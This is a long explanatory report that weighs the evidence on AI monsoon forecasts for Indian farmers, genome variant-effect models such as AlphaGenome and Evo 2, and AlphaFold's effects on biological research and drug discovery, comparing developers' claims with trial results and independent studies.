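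These figures come from what farmers told government call centres in telephone surveys. The document mentions no comparison group, which matters because farmers change their plans every year as the weather develops. Some farmers may also have said what they thought the caller wanted to hear.

PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a more rigorous study in Odisha. Farmers in 57 randomly chosen blocks (subdivisions of a district) received voice calls and text messages, while farmers in 61 other blocks received only the texts. PxD surveyed about 2,000 of these farmers on their decisions, costs and harvests. PxD lists the study as complete but gives no results. Any results will measure only what the calls added to the texts, which may understate the effect of having a forecast at all.

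Aitken and colleagues argue that decisions are a better measure of a forecast's value than profits. Suppose a forecast correctly gives an 80% chance of a flood, farmers pay for protection, and no flood comes. A study of that season would find that the forecast had cost them money. Farmers may also accept a lower average income in return for less risk of ruin, for example by buying drought-tolerant seed that yields less. The argument is sound if the probabilities are accurate and farmers understand them, but it can show only that some farmers benefit, not by how much.

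The size of the benefit is therefore still unknown. Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate in economics who co-directs the Chicago forecasting initiative, has said that such programmes probably generate more than $100 for farmers for each dollar the government spends. He gave this figure before the researchers had finished surveying farmers about the 2025 season, so it cannot be a measurement of what the programme achieved. It may still be right, since text messages are very cheap.

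### An earlier trial, and Google's income claim

The best evidence on incomes comes from a randomised trial in 2022 that did not use AI. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, divided 250 villages in Telangana into three groups. One received a forecast of the monsoon's start about 40 days ahead, another was offered insurance, and the third received neither. The forecast came from a statistical method developed at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany. The method had predicted the monsoon's start to within a week in each of the previous ten years.

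The forecast was for an average monsoon, which was correct, but its effect depended on what each farmer had expected:

- **Farmers who had expected early rains** received bad news, since a later start means a shorter growing season. They cultivated 22% less land than similar farmers without the forecast.
- **Farmers who had expected late rains** received good news. They cultivated 21% more land, spent 31% more on supplies and labour, and were 17 percentage points more likely to grow a cash crop.
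- **Farmers whose expectations were about right** changed little.

The trial therefore shows clearly that farmers act on a forecast they trust, but the effect on their finances is much less clear. Farm profits fell by about $400 among farmers who received bad news, though this estimate is imprecise. Average profits in the villages without the forecast were $971. Farmers who received good news made no measurable gain in profit, probably in part because of heavy flooding in July. *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, estimates that these farmers lost about $200 more in crops than similar farmers without the forecast, because they had planted more valuable ones.

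Food consumption rose by 7%, or 87 cents per person a month, across all the farmers who received the forecast. This result looks weaker after the researchers adjust for the number of outcomes they tested. An index that combines food and other spending, savings, livestock and possessions also rose slightly. The gain was a little over half of what another study found for a large irrigation scheme, which is impressive given how cheap a forecast is.

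Graham and Hoyer (2025) wrote on Google's blog, in *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions*, that the Chicago study found that forecasts led to "an almost doubling of their annual income." The trial did not find this. The claim seems to come from a press release by the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago about the first version of the study, which reported an almost doubling of *business profits* among the over-optimistic farmers. These profits came from shops and other non-farm businesses, which only 14% of farmers in the trial owned.

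The later analysis supports even the original claim less strongly. It puts the rise in business profits at $80, about half the average, and cannot rule out that there was no rise. The same farmers earned about $400 less from farming. Graham and Hoyer thus turned an uncertain gain in a minor source of income, for about a third of the farmers, into a doubling of income for all of them. They also used it to illustrate the value of an AI programme, although the trial had tested a different forecast that did not use AI.

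### The 2026 monsoon

The India Meteorological Department (IMD) now has its own AI forecast. Mukherjee (2026), in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*, reported in May that it combines AI with physics-based models and gives the probable start of the rains up to four weeks ahead, with an update every Wednesday. It covers 3,196 blocks in 15 states and one territory, so its forecasts are much more local than those of 2025. IMD does not appear to have published an assessment of their accuracy.

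The season was hard for farmers. IMD had predicted that the monsoon would reach Kerala on 26 May, give or take four days, but according to Deccan Chronicle's *Monsoon* (2026), it arrived about five days outside that margin. That error was in the traditional forecast for Kerala, so it is not evidence against the new block-level model. *Monsoon-2026* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the season ended with 13% less rain than normal, a mild drought, after a long break in the rains in August. Even a perfect forecast of when the rains would begin would not have warned farmers about that break.

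### Lives saved

Weather forecasts can also save lives, both in storms and on ordinary hot and cold days. Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, in *Fatal Errors*, estimate that making US forecasts 50% more accurate would save 2,200 lives a year. They compared twelve years of records of all US deaths with the forecasts people had received.

The researchers found that deaths rose when the forecast was too mild but did not fall when it was too extreme. Errors therefore caused deaths on balance, and smaller errors would cause fewer. Greater accuracy would not have saved lives if the two kinds of error had been equally common and the extra care people took after overly extreme forecasts had prevented as many deaths as overly mild forecasts caused.

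They also estimate that the American public would be willing to pay $112 billion over the rest of the century for this 50% improvement. They inferred the value from people's behavior rather than by asking them. But the improvement is far larger than WeatherNext Cyclones' advantage of about 11% over ECMWF's ensemble, though the two figures use different measures of accuracy. The estimate also applies to a rich country, where most people see a forecast and can act on it.

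The benefits of better hurricane forecasts are harder to quantify. Burlig and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that such forecasts are valuable, including a 2023 study by Molina and Rudik. However, the record of Google's model in 2025 and 2026 covers only how accurately it predicted storms' positions and wind speeds. To count the lives it saved, researchers would need to know which evacuation orders it changed and how many people left who would otherwise have stayed.

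### Who is left out

People in poor countries have had the worst forecasts. Masiwal and colleagues note that a forecast for tomorrow in a low-income country is sometimes less accurate than a forecast for next week in a high-income one. Many weather services cannot afford the supercomputers that physics-based models need. A free AI model that runs on a desktop removes much of that cost, which may matter more than making forecasts a few per cent more accurate in places where they are already good.

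The Chicago team hopes to repeat the Indian programme elsewhere. *India's AI monsoon predictions 'inspire investment'* (2025), a SciDev.Net article, reports that the work has started with Bangladesh, Chile, Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria, and that the plan is to reach 30 countries by the end of 2027. Few places have rain-gauge records as long as India's, but the combined forecast lost little accuracy when Aitken and colleagues gave the statistical part of their system fewer years of data.

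A good forecast can only help people if it reaches them. The Indian ministry found its recipients through official registers of farmers, including one from a support scheme for landholders. Tenants and farm labourers are likely to be missing from that register, although their income also depends on the rains. Text messages also do little for people who cannot read them, which is one reason to test voice calls.

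Others receive the warning but cannot afford to act on it. *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) points to weak local advice and a lack of irrigation among small farmers during the late monsoon of 2026. A farmer with no savings may be unable to buy different seed at short notice, and is also the least able to withstand the losses from a wrong forecast. Arun Shanker, a crop scientist in Hyderabad, told SciDev.Net that if a forecast wrongly predicts an early start to the monsoon, farmers can lose their seedlings and part of the season, and have to pay to sow again.

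Insurance might help with this. In the Telangana trial, farmers who received it invested more, but Burlig and colleagues found little evidence that they ended up better off, probably because the floods hit them especially hard. The farmers were also willing to pay very little for either insurance or forecasts. For forecasts, that may be partly because they are easy to get from a neighbour. If so, governments and charities will probably have to pay for forecasts to reach the poorest farmers, even when the models are free.

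## What do AI models of the genome predict, and how well?

Nobody knows what most changes in human DNA do, and testing a single one in the laboratory can take months. Models that predict these effects could therefore be very useful, but they are much harder to check than weather models.

### Why most variants are hard to interpret

DNA is a long string of chemical letters, each an A, C, G or T, and the human genome has about 3 billion of them. A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells use to make a product, usually a protein. Only about 2% of the genome codes for proteins, but some of the rest controls when, where and how strongly each gene is active. An *enhancer*, for example, is a short stretch of DNA that can raise a gene's activity from hundreds of thousands of letters away.

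A *variant* is a difference, often of a single letter, from the reference genome, the standard sequence that geneticists use for comparison. If the variant is in protein-coding DNA, a geneticist can use a table to look up how it changes the protein, but there is no such table for non-coding DNA. Switzerland Omics (2026), a genomics blog, explains that one changed letter there might affect where regulatory proteins attach, how accessible the DNA is, or how the cell processes the gene's RNA copy, possibly in only one type of cell. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 98% of the variants observed in people are non-coding.

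Researchers can narrow the search statistically by comparing the DNA of many people with and without a disease and looking for variants that are more common among the patients. But people usually inherit neighbouring variants together, so a whole group may show the same association even if only one contributes to the disease. And too few people have rare variants for this comparison to work. *Variant effect prediction* is meant to help with both problems by using the DNA sequence itself to estimate what a variant does.

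### Predicting how cells use DNA

AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind published in Nature in January 2026, predicts the results of laboratory experiments. In one common experiment, researchers measure how much RNA a tissue makes from each part of the genome. In another, they measure how accessible the DNA is. Either way they get a number for each position, and geneticists call the resulting row of numbers a track. Avsec and colleagues describe how the model learns to predict these tracks:

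1. The developers gathered 5,930 human tracks and 1,128 mouse tracks from public archives. They cover 11 types of measurement in many tissues and cell types.

2. The network takes in a million letters of DNA at a time. Some of its layers pick up short patterns, such as the few letters to which a particular protein attaches, while others relate distant parts of the sequence to one another. It then predicts all the tracks at once, some of them letter by letter.

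3. Training then works as it does for the weather models, with laboratory measurements in place of past weather. To test the method, the developers trained some versions on three quarters of the genome and checked them on the rest.

4. Finally, they trained a single "student" network to reproduce the average output of several "teacher" networks on DNA with random mutations. This made the student better at handling altered sequences.

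The developers did not teach AlphaGenome which variants cause disease. To score a variant, they run the model twice, once on the original sequence and once on the altered one, and compare the results:

variant effect = prediction for the altered sequence − prediction for the original sequence

If the model predicts a gene activity of 80 units in the liver with the original letter and 40 with the new one, it is predicting that the variant halves the gene's activity there. The part of the sequence to compare depends on the question. According to *Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation* (2026), the recommended method uses a window of 501 letters around the variant for accessibility, but the whole gene for *splicing*, the process in which a cell cuts sections out of an RNA copy and joins up the rest. Scoring a variant takes less than a second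 on a high-end AI chip.

Avsec and colleagues give the example of a variant on chromosome 22 that replaces an A with a C. People with the C have lower activity of a gene called *APOL4* in the colon, and AlphaGenome correctly predicts the drop. To find out why, the researchers changed each nearby letter in turn and reran the model. The results suggest that the variant disrupts a signal for splicing.

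The team also tested AlphaGenome on mutations that cause a form of leukaemia by raising the activity of the gene *TAL1*. One of these mutations adds two letters of DNA about 7,500 letters from the gene. AlphaGenome predicted the higher activity and traced it to a new attachment site for the protein MYB, as laboratory researchers had found in 2014. This is encouraging, although the team already knew which mutations to examine and what those mutations did.

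### Predicting DNA itself

A *genomic language model* learns from DNA alone, without laboratory measurements of what the DNA does. The best known is Evo 2, announced in February 2025. It works much like the large language models behind chatbots, but learns to predict the next letter of DNA instead of the next word. According to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, it has 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters from more than 128,000 genomes. *Foundation models in plant molecular biology* reports that those genomes come from all the main branches of life and that the model can take in up to a million letters at once.

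Researchers can score a variant with such a model by comparing how probable the two sequences are:

score = log (probability of the altered sequence / probability of the original sequence)

If the model gives the usual letter a 90% chance and the variant a 1% chance, the variant is 90 times less likely, before counting any effect on the letters that follow. An unlikely variant may be harmful because natural selection tends to remove harmful changes, so a letter that has stayed the same across many species probably does something important.

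This kind of score needs no experiments and can cover any part of any genome. But it does not show which gene a variant affects, in which tissue, or whether it raises or lowers activity. A change can also be unusual without being harmful. AlphaGenome's predictions are more useful for working out how a variant acts, while a language model's score is more of a general warning. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* calls Evo 2 a milestone but describes practical obstacles to using it with patients.

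A model that predicts DNA can also generate it. In *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, researchers gave earlier versions of Evo part of a well-known bacterial gene and had them complete it. They then prompted the models with the surrounding DNA to generate new genes with related functions. *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics* (2026) describes another model, megaDNA, that generates whole artificial genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Generating DNA is useful for biological design, but it makes misuse a more serious concern than it is for a model that only scores variants.

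### Scoring changes in proteins

A *missense* variant replaces one of a protein's amino acids with another. Models for these variants have been around for longer, and they have the advantage of being able to compare versions of the same protein from many species. These versions show which amino acids have persisted through evolution at each position, and models such as EVE learn from them. Google DeepMind's AlphaMissense, released in 2023, is an adaptation of AlphaFold that classifies variants as likely harmful, likely benign or uncertain.

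How well such a model ranks against other tools can depend on how researchers test it. *Deep generative models of LDLR protein structure to predict variant pathogenicity* (2023) looked at a protein that removes LDL cholesterol from the blood. EVE and PolyPhen-2, an older program trained on variants that people had already classified, were among the tools that best matched the classifications in ClinVar, a public archive of variants. But when the researchers compared the tools with laboratory measurements of how much LDL the altered proteins took up, EVE was among the best and PolyPhen-2 among the worst. A tool may agree with existing classifications partly because it has learned the habits of the people who made them.

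A score for a variant in one gene may also not mean the same as that score in another gene. This matters when a patient with a rare disease has suspicious variants in several genes, because a badly damaged protein that the body can manage without can matter less than a slightly damaged one that it needs. *Deep generative modeling of the human proteome*, a 2024 preprint, introduced popEVE to deal with this problem. The model combines evolutionary evidence with data on variants in the general population, and its scores are meant to be comparable across all human proteins. A doctor could then rank a patient's variants by likely severity, even if nobody else is known to have the same condition. The study also used popEVE to propose more than a hundred new candidate genes for rare disorders.

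PopEVE still covers only proteins. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas*, released in September 2026, covers both coding and non-coding variants. It has predictions for all 9 billion possible single-letter changes to the genome (3 billion positions with three alternatives each). Each variant has an AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score, which combines the predictions of AlphaGenome and AlphaMissense.

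### How accurate is AlphaGenome?

Avsec and colleagues tested AlphaGenome on 26 tasks in predicting the effects of genetic variants, comparing it with the strongest other model available for each. AlphaGenome did as well or better on 25, which is impressive for a single model, though some of the margins were small.

| Task | Measure | AlphaGenome | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on gene activity, including direction | Rank correlation | 0.49 | 0.39 |
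| Direction of that effect only | auROC | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Telling causal variants from others, with extra training | auROC | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Harmful variants far from splice sites | auPRC | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Harmful variants near splice sites | auPRC | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Harmful missense variants that AlphaMissense had rated likely benign | auPRC | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Variants that disrupt splicing in a laboratory test | auPRC | 0.51 | 0.54 |

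All three measures have a maximum of 1. A rank correlation of 0 means the predicted order is no better than random. For direction, an auROC of 0.80 means that if we pick one variant that raises a gene's activity and one that lowers it, the model will put them in the right order 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The auPRC summarises how many of the harmful variants a model finds and how many false alarms it raises, and a figure of 0.18 is poor for most practical purposes.

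The first three rows use data from GTEx, a project that measured gene activity in dozens of human tissues. Researchers had used statistics to identify the variants most likely to cause differences in gene activity between donors. AlphaGenome predicted the direction of these effects much better than their size. Across 17,675 variants, the rank correlation between predicted and observed effects was 0.50, but it fell to 0.10 for size alone. The model may therefore correctly predict that a variant lowers a gene's activity but give little indication of how much.

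AlphaGenome's most extreme predictions were more reliable. When the researchers set the threshold so that 90% of the predicted directions were right, the model predicted a direction for 41% of the GTEx variants, compared with 19% for Borzoi, the previous leading model. They also applied AlphaGenome to 18,537 groups of neighbouring variants that earlier studies had linked to diseases and other traits. At a threshold that gave 80% accuracy on the GTEx variants, it predicted a direction for at least one variant in 49% of the groups. A more cautious method, which accounted for how likely each variant was to be the causal one, reduced this to 11%.

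AlphaGenome is specialised compared with a chatbot but broad for a model of DNA. It outperformed several narrower models at their own tasks, including one that predicts only how DNA folds and another that predicts only where genes start being copied into RNA. Versions of AlphaGenome trained on a single group of measurements usually did worse than the full model. Breadth has therefore mostly helped within genomics, although a narrower program, Pangolin, did better on the laboratory splicing test.

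Outside experts have welcomed the Atlas, with some reservations. In Randolph and Hall's *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases*, Jonathan Sebat, a psychiatric geneticist at the University of California, San Diego, said his laboratory could now look up predictions instead of computing them. But Randolph and Hall describe the Atlas as far less accurate than AlphaFold's database of protein structures, and Žiga Avsec, who leads genomics at Google DeepMind, presents it as a starting point for research. In Live Science's *Google DeepMind's latest AI tool promises a new era for genetics research*, Greg Findlay of the Francis Crick Institute in London called the Atlas a great resource, but the article also reported that experts advise caution because the predictions are not always accurate.

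### AlphaGenome 2 and the right kind of cell

Nearly all of a person's cells contain the same DNA, but a heart cell and an immune cell use different parts of it, so a variant may affect one but not the other. The first AlphaGenome was trained mostly on data from whole tissues, which contain many types of cell, and from cell lines grown in laboratories. It did not distinguish well between similar cell types.

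AlphaGenome 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2026, takes the type of cell as a second input. In *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues describe adding thousands of tracks from experiments that measure cells one at a time. In the last stage of training, the model learned from 107 million human cells to infer a cell's type or state from its gene activity. Researchers can now give it data on a kind of cell that was not in its training data and get predictions without retraining it.

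The main test was whether the model could find the variants that cause differences in gene activity within particular cell types. Gayoso and colleagues set the threshold so that 90% of the variants it picked out were correct, and it detected about twice as many causal variants as the earlier model. *AI能从DNA锁定致病细胞了！谷歌AlphaGenome 2帮助糖尿病癌症寻找新药靶点* (文婷, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that across 28 types of immune cell the new model found 30% of the causal variants, compared with 16% for the first AlphaGenome after extra training on single cells. For every 100 causal variants, the new model would therefore pick out about 33 variants, 30 of them correctly, and miss 70 of the causal ones.

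The same article quotes James Lee, whose team had spent a year and a half on experiments to explain a genetic clue to inflammatory bowel disease. AlphaGenome 2 reproduced the key finding in half an hour, but researchers could tell the prediction was correct only because the experiments had already established the answer.

### Distant effects and differences between people

AlphaGenome's input is long enough to cover most regulatory effects. Of 471 pairs of enhancers and genes that laboratory experiments had confirmed, 465 were less than a million letters apart. But the model has not fully learned to use the distant DNA in its input. Avsec and colleagues found that its accuracy fell with distance and that it underestimated the effects of very distant enhancers. They list predicting the effects of regulatory elements more than 100,000 letters away as an unsolved problem.

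Sequence models have a second weakness, which matters more for personal medicine. They are fairly good at predicting which of two genes will be more active in the liver, but much worse at predicting which of two people has more activity of the same gene. The two people may differ at many places around the gene, with some variants raising its activity and others lowering it, so a few mistakes about direction can reverse the prediction. AlphaGenome was trained on a reference genome, which contains little direct evidence of how such variants combine. Avsec and colleagues call predicting personal genomes a known weakness of such models and had not tested AlphaGenome on it.

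The obvious remedy is to train on many people's genomes. VariantFormer, from the research organisation Biohub, uses 21,000 tissue samples from 2,330 people, with each donor's DNA matched to measurements of their gene activity. According to Biohub's *Genomics research for all*, this lets the model learn how variants work in combination and against different genetic backgrounds. The approach makes sense, but 2,330 people is few when each genome has millions of variants, many of them rare. Solving the problem may take far larger collections, which someone would have to pay to produce, whereas text from the internet already exists.

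### When simple methods do as well

The most serious negative results concern a different type of model, which predicts how a whole cell responds when researchers change one of its genes. In a typical experiment, they switch off a gene and measure how the activity of all the others changes. There are far too many combinations of gene changes to test in the laboratory, so a reliable model would be valuable to drug companies. Several groups have trained large foundation models on data from tens of millions of cells, partly for this purpose.

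In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) found that five of these foundation models and two other deep-learning models predicted the effects of changing genes no better than deliberately simple methods. One of the simple methods predicts the effect of changing two genes by adding up the effects of changing each alone. If switching off gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 2 units and switching off gene B lowers it by 1, the method predicts that switching off both will raise it by 1.

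Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), all from the drug company Pfizer, also found in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* that a simple method of their own outperformed the best deep-learning models. *Systema* (2025) compared three established models with plain averages on ten datasets. When researchers had changed a single gene, the average gave the same prediction whichever gene it was, yet it performed about as well as the models.

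Such a crude method can do well because different genetic changes often affect cells in partly the same way, for example by slowing their growth. A model that predicts only this shared response will score well on average. But someone looking for a drug target wants to know which effects are specific to each gene, and the usual scores don't measure whether a model has learned that.

Defenders of the foundation models argue that the benchmarks use the wrong measures. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, agrees that many comparisons have favoured simple methods, but notes that several newer ones use measures on which foundation models do better, and says "the jury is still out". Newer models may also be useful for questions that older ones could not handle. The one in *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025), for instance, predicts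 responses to drugs as well as to genetic changes. But in July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* still reported that a method with no neural network was competitive with deep-learning models on four datasets.

These results show that an enormous amount of data does not guarantee a useful scientific model. They do not show that a simple formula is as good as AlphaGenome, which does a different job. In a test of matching enhancers to the genes they control, AlphaGenome easily beat a method that used only the distance between them. As with the Indian monsoon forecasts, a model's apparent success depends heavily on what its developers compare it with.

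### What a score can tell a doctor

Suppose a child has an unexplained illness, and genetic testing finds a suspicious variant. From the symptoms and family history, the doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that the variant is causing the illness. A model then gives the variant a high score. In earlier tests, such scores were ten times as common among disease-causing variants as among harmless ones.

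The easiest way to work out the new probability is to imagine 1,000 such cases. In 100 of them the variant causes the illness, and in 900 it does not. If 50% of the harmful variants get a high score, then 5% of the harmless ones do too, which gives 50 true alarms and 45 false ones. The chance that a high-scoring variant is the cause is therefore

50 / (50 + 45) ≈ 53%

The score has moved the variant from an unlikely explanation to a slightly better than even bet. That may justify further tests, but it is not a diagnosis. The answer also depends heavily on the doctor's starting estimate:

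| Chance before the score | Chance after a high score |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 91% |

A low score would be less informative. In the same 1,000 cases, 50 harmful variants and 855 harmless ones would score low, so a low score would reduce the chance that the variant is the cause from 10% to only about 5.5%. Doctors should be particularly careful about ruling out non-coding variants because of low scores, since Avsec and colleagues found that strict thresholds on AlphaGenome's scores missed most of the variants that affect people's traits.

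The calculation depends on how much more common high scores are among harmful variants, which an AVI score does not provide because it only ranks variants. ARiN (2026), in *AlphaGenome Atlas 實戰*, a guide for developers on the Taiwanese site iThome, explains that a score of 10 puts a variant in the top 10% of all possible single-letter changes, 20 in the top 1%, and 30 in the top 0.1%. About 90 million of the 9 billion possible changes score 20 or higher, and a score of 20 does not mean a 99% chance of disease.

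A ranking also doesn't show whether one damaged copy of the gene is enough to cause illness or both must be damaged, and it doesn't take the child's symptoms into account. Under the American guidelines for classifying variants, experts weigh computer predictions alongside clinical, family, population and laboratory evidence.

A second piece of evidence as strong as the first would raise the probability from 53% to about 92%, but only if the two were independent, and two AI scores often are not. The AVI score already includes AlphaMissense's prediction, so a doctor who used both would count the same evidence twice. A laboratory test of the altered protein, or a relative who has the variant but not the illness, would give the doctor more information.

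## Have AlphaFold and the genome models changed research and medicine?

AlphaFold has a longer record of use than the other specialised models described so far. Biologists have had its predictions since July 2021, long enough to see what they did with them. It is easy to show that people use a tool, harder to show that it changed what they discovered, and harder still to show that it made any patient healthier.

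### How AlphaFold predicts a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds. Researchers can determine their order cheaply from DNA, where three letters code for each amino acid. Measuring the shape of the folded chain is much more difficult. In the most common method, X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the protein's shape from the pattern the rays make. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, say that a single structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Fewer than 0.1% of known proteins have a measured structure.

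AlphaFold 2 gets much of its information from evolution. Many species have their own version of the same protein. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one may spoil the fit unless the other changes too, so the two tend to vary together across species. The network uses such patterns in a large set of related sequences to infer which parts of the chain lie close together. It then predicts a position for every amino acid and gives each a confidence score from 0 to 100.

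The network learned how these patterns relate to real shapes from examples in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that dates from the early 1970s. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit their structures there before they can publish. The archive holds about 130,000 distinct protein structures, and measuring them again at $100,000 each would cost about $13 billion.

The CASP contest also used experimental structures to test AlphaFold, scoring each prediction out of 100 for how closely it matched the measured structure. The organisers treat a score of 90 as equal to an experimental result. Hill and Stein report that winners rarely averaged more than 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

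AlphaFold's predictions have limits that matter for medicine. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predicted and measured structures, in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were in the wrong position. AlphaFold 2 usually predicts a protein's default shape, but a chemist may need the shape it takes with a drug attached. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* adds that "largely solved" describes performance on a benchmark. Many proteins work as parts of larger molecular machines, which structural biologists still have much to learn about.

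### Who uses it

More than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used AlphaFold's free database of predictions, according to FEBS Network's *AlphaFold five years on*. Some may have looked up only one protein once, so the figure shows how widely the database has been used more than how important it has been.

Citations give a better idea of how much researchers rely on AlphaFold. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that about a fifth of the new structures deposited in the Protein Data Bank in 2024 came with papers that cited it. Hill and Stein put the share across all protein science papers at about 2%. They suspect that many users don't cite it, and point out that very few papers in any field are cited even that widely.

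One of their examples shows how a prediction can lead to a discovery. The biochemist Andrea Pauli wanted to know how sperm and egg recognise each other. Her laboratory had found a protein called Bouncer on the surface of zebrafish eggs, but not what it attached to on the sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein that nobody had connected with reproduction, which led the team to suspect that Bouncer attaches to a complex of Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins. The laboratory's experiments then supported this idea.

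### Did it change what biologists study?

Stories like Pauli's cannot show what would have happened without AlphaFold. A simple comparison of users with non-users cannot show this either, because the best laboratories may adopt new tools first. The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found that papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, and that research building on it was 23–34% more likely to be cited in a patent. However, researchers who used AlphaFold 2 saw no rise in clinical citations, and the patent effect was similar to that of other advanced methods in the field.

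*AI in Science*, a Google paper (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), cites four studies that each use a different method to isolate AlphaFold's effects. Hill and Stein's is the broadest. Before AlphaFold, 43,855 of the proteins in their sample had a measured structure and 502,791 did not. AlphaFold added little to what biologists knew about the proteins with measured structures, so those could serve as a comparison group. If AlphaFold mattered, research should have shifted towards the proteins without them.

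From 2022 to 2024, papers on proteins whose structures were previously unsolved rose by 16–25% relative to papers on the solved ones, depending on how the researchers counted papers that covered several proteins. By 2024 the difference had reached 35–40%. The researchers excluded papers that only report a structure, so the count reflects work on what proteins do, how cells make them and how they contribute to disease.

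Hill and Stein's lowest estimate is a gain for unsolved proteins relative to solved ones. It implies that for every 100 papers a year the database they used recorded on each group before AlphaFold, it recorded about 71 on unsolved proteins and 61 on solved ones afterwards. The estimated gain is the ratio between these figures (71 / 61 ≈ 1.16). Both counts fell, probably because curators take years to add recent papers. The study therefore shows that biologists moved towards neglected proteins, but not that they produced more research in total.

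Two further checks suggest that AlphaFold caused the move. By 2024, papers on the unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold about 50% more often than papers on the solved ones. DeepMind made no predictions for chains of fewer than 15 amino acids, so Hill and Stein also compared proteins just above and below that cutoff. Research on those just long enough to get a prediction grew much faster, but there were so few proteins that the size of the effect is very uncertain.

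### Are laboratories exploring or filling in?

Hill and Stein found that structural biologists deposited measured structures at about the same rate after AlphaFold as before, but AlphaFold made part of their job easier. To interpret an X-ray pattern, researchers usually start from the known structure of a similar protein, and they can use an AlphaFold prediction when no such structure exists. Before 2021, proteins with no known similar structure were about 40 percentage points less likely than others to be solved this way. By early 2024, the gap was under ten points.

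Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, reached a less encouraging conclusion about where that effort goes. They compared proteins by how much of the chain AlphaFold 2 could predict with reasonable confidence. Deposits of measured structures rose by 41% for a protein it could predict completely, relative to one it could not predict at all. Few proteins are at either extreme, and the same estimate implies a difference of about 15% between a protein with 90% coverage and one with 50%.

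Nearly all the growth came from further work on proteins that laboratories had already solved, where deposits rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and the proteins that were newly solved tended to be close relatives of solved ones. Laboratories produced more structures of known proteins in new shapes or attached to other molecules, which can be very useful for designing drugs. But the rate of structures with an entirely new fold fell by 62%. Mohnen and Gans worry about this because the archive is also the training data for future models.

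Sun and colleagues found nearly the opposite. The share of new structures that came from unfamiliar groups of proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline stopped after AlphaFold 2, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than if the decline had continued.

Differences in method explain some of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues compared the whole field with its own past, so any other change around 2021 could be mixed in with AlphaFold's effect. Mohnen and Gans compared well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins over the same years, which removes such changes but also any encouragement AlphaFold gave to research on both kinds. This can't explain all of the disagreement, because Sun and colleagues saw the decline stop mainly among well-predicted proteins, where Mohnen and Gans saw exploration shrink. It is therefore still unclear how AlphaFold affected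 exploration by the laboratories that measure structures. There is more agreement about the biologists who use structures. Sun and colleagues, like Hill and Stein, found that these biologists had turned towards less familiar proteins.

The other two studies in Google's list address narrower questions. According to Hill and Stein, Jerry Qian (2026) found that within narrow classes of protein, structural biologists moved away from the proteins AlphaFold predicts very well, especially where few other researchers needed the structure. Hill and Stein found almost no such movement in the field as a whole. Mohnen and Gans, who found more experiments on well-predicted proteins, consider Qian's result compatible with their own. Predictions may replace experiments on the proteins AlphaFold predicts best, but make experiments easier across the wider range that Mohnen and Gans studied.

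Cavalli's *Responding to Advances in AI* examines the academic laboratories that had competed against the first AlphaFold in 2018. Those with specialist leaders expanded and hired more computer scientists, while those with generalist leaders shrank. The study provides evidence of how laboratories reorganise when a company overtakes them, but little about what they went on to discover.

### From a known shape to a drug target

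Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein and change what it does. If chemists know the protein's shape, they can use a computer to screen out molecules that are unlikely to fit before testing any, and once they have a promising one, they can see which changes might make it fit better.

HIV is the classic case. Early in the AIDS epidemic, researchers showed that the virus could not produce infectious copies without the enzyme HIV-1 protease. Others measured the enzyme's structure in 1989, chemists designed molecules to block it, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first of them, saquinavir, in 1995. Going from structure to approval took six years, even under emergency procedures, and developing a drug usually takes 10 to 15. The lack of an approved drug five years after AlphaFold's release therefore does not mean that it has failed.

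An effect might already be visible at the start of the process, when chemists test which molecules attach to a protein. Hill and Stein counted these tests in a public database and found no clear shift towards the proteins whose shapes AlphaFold had revealed. Their best estimate is a rise of 2%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%, so an increase as large as the one in basic research is still possible. The database also misses much of this work because drug companies keep it private.

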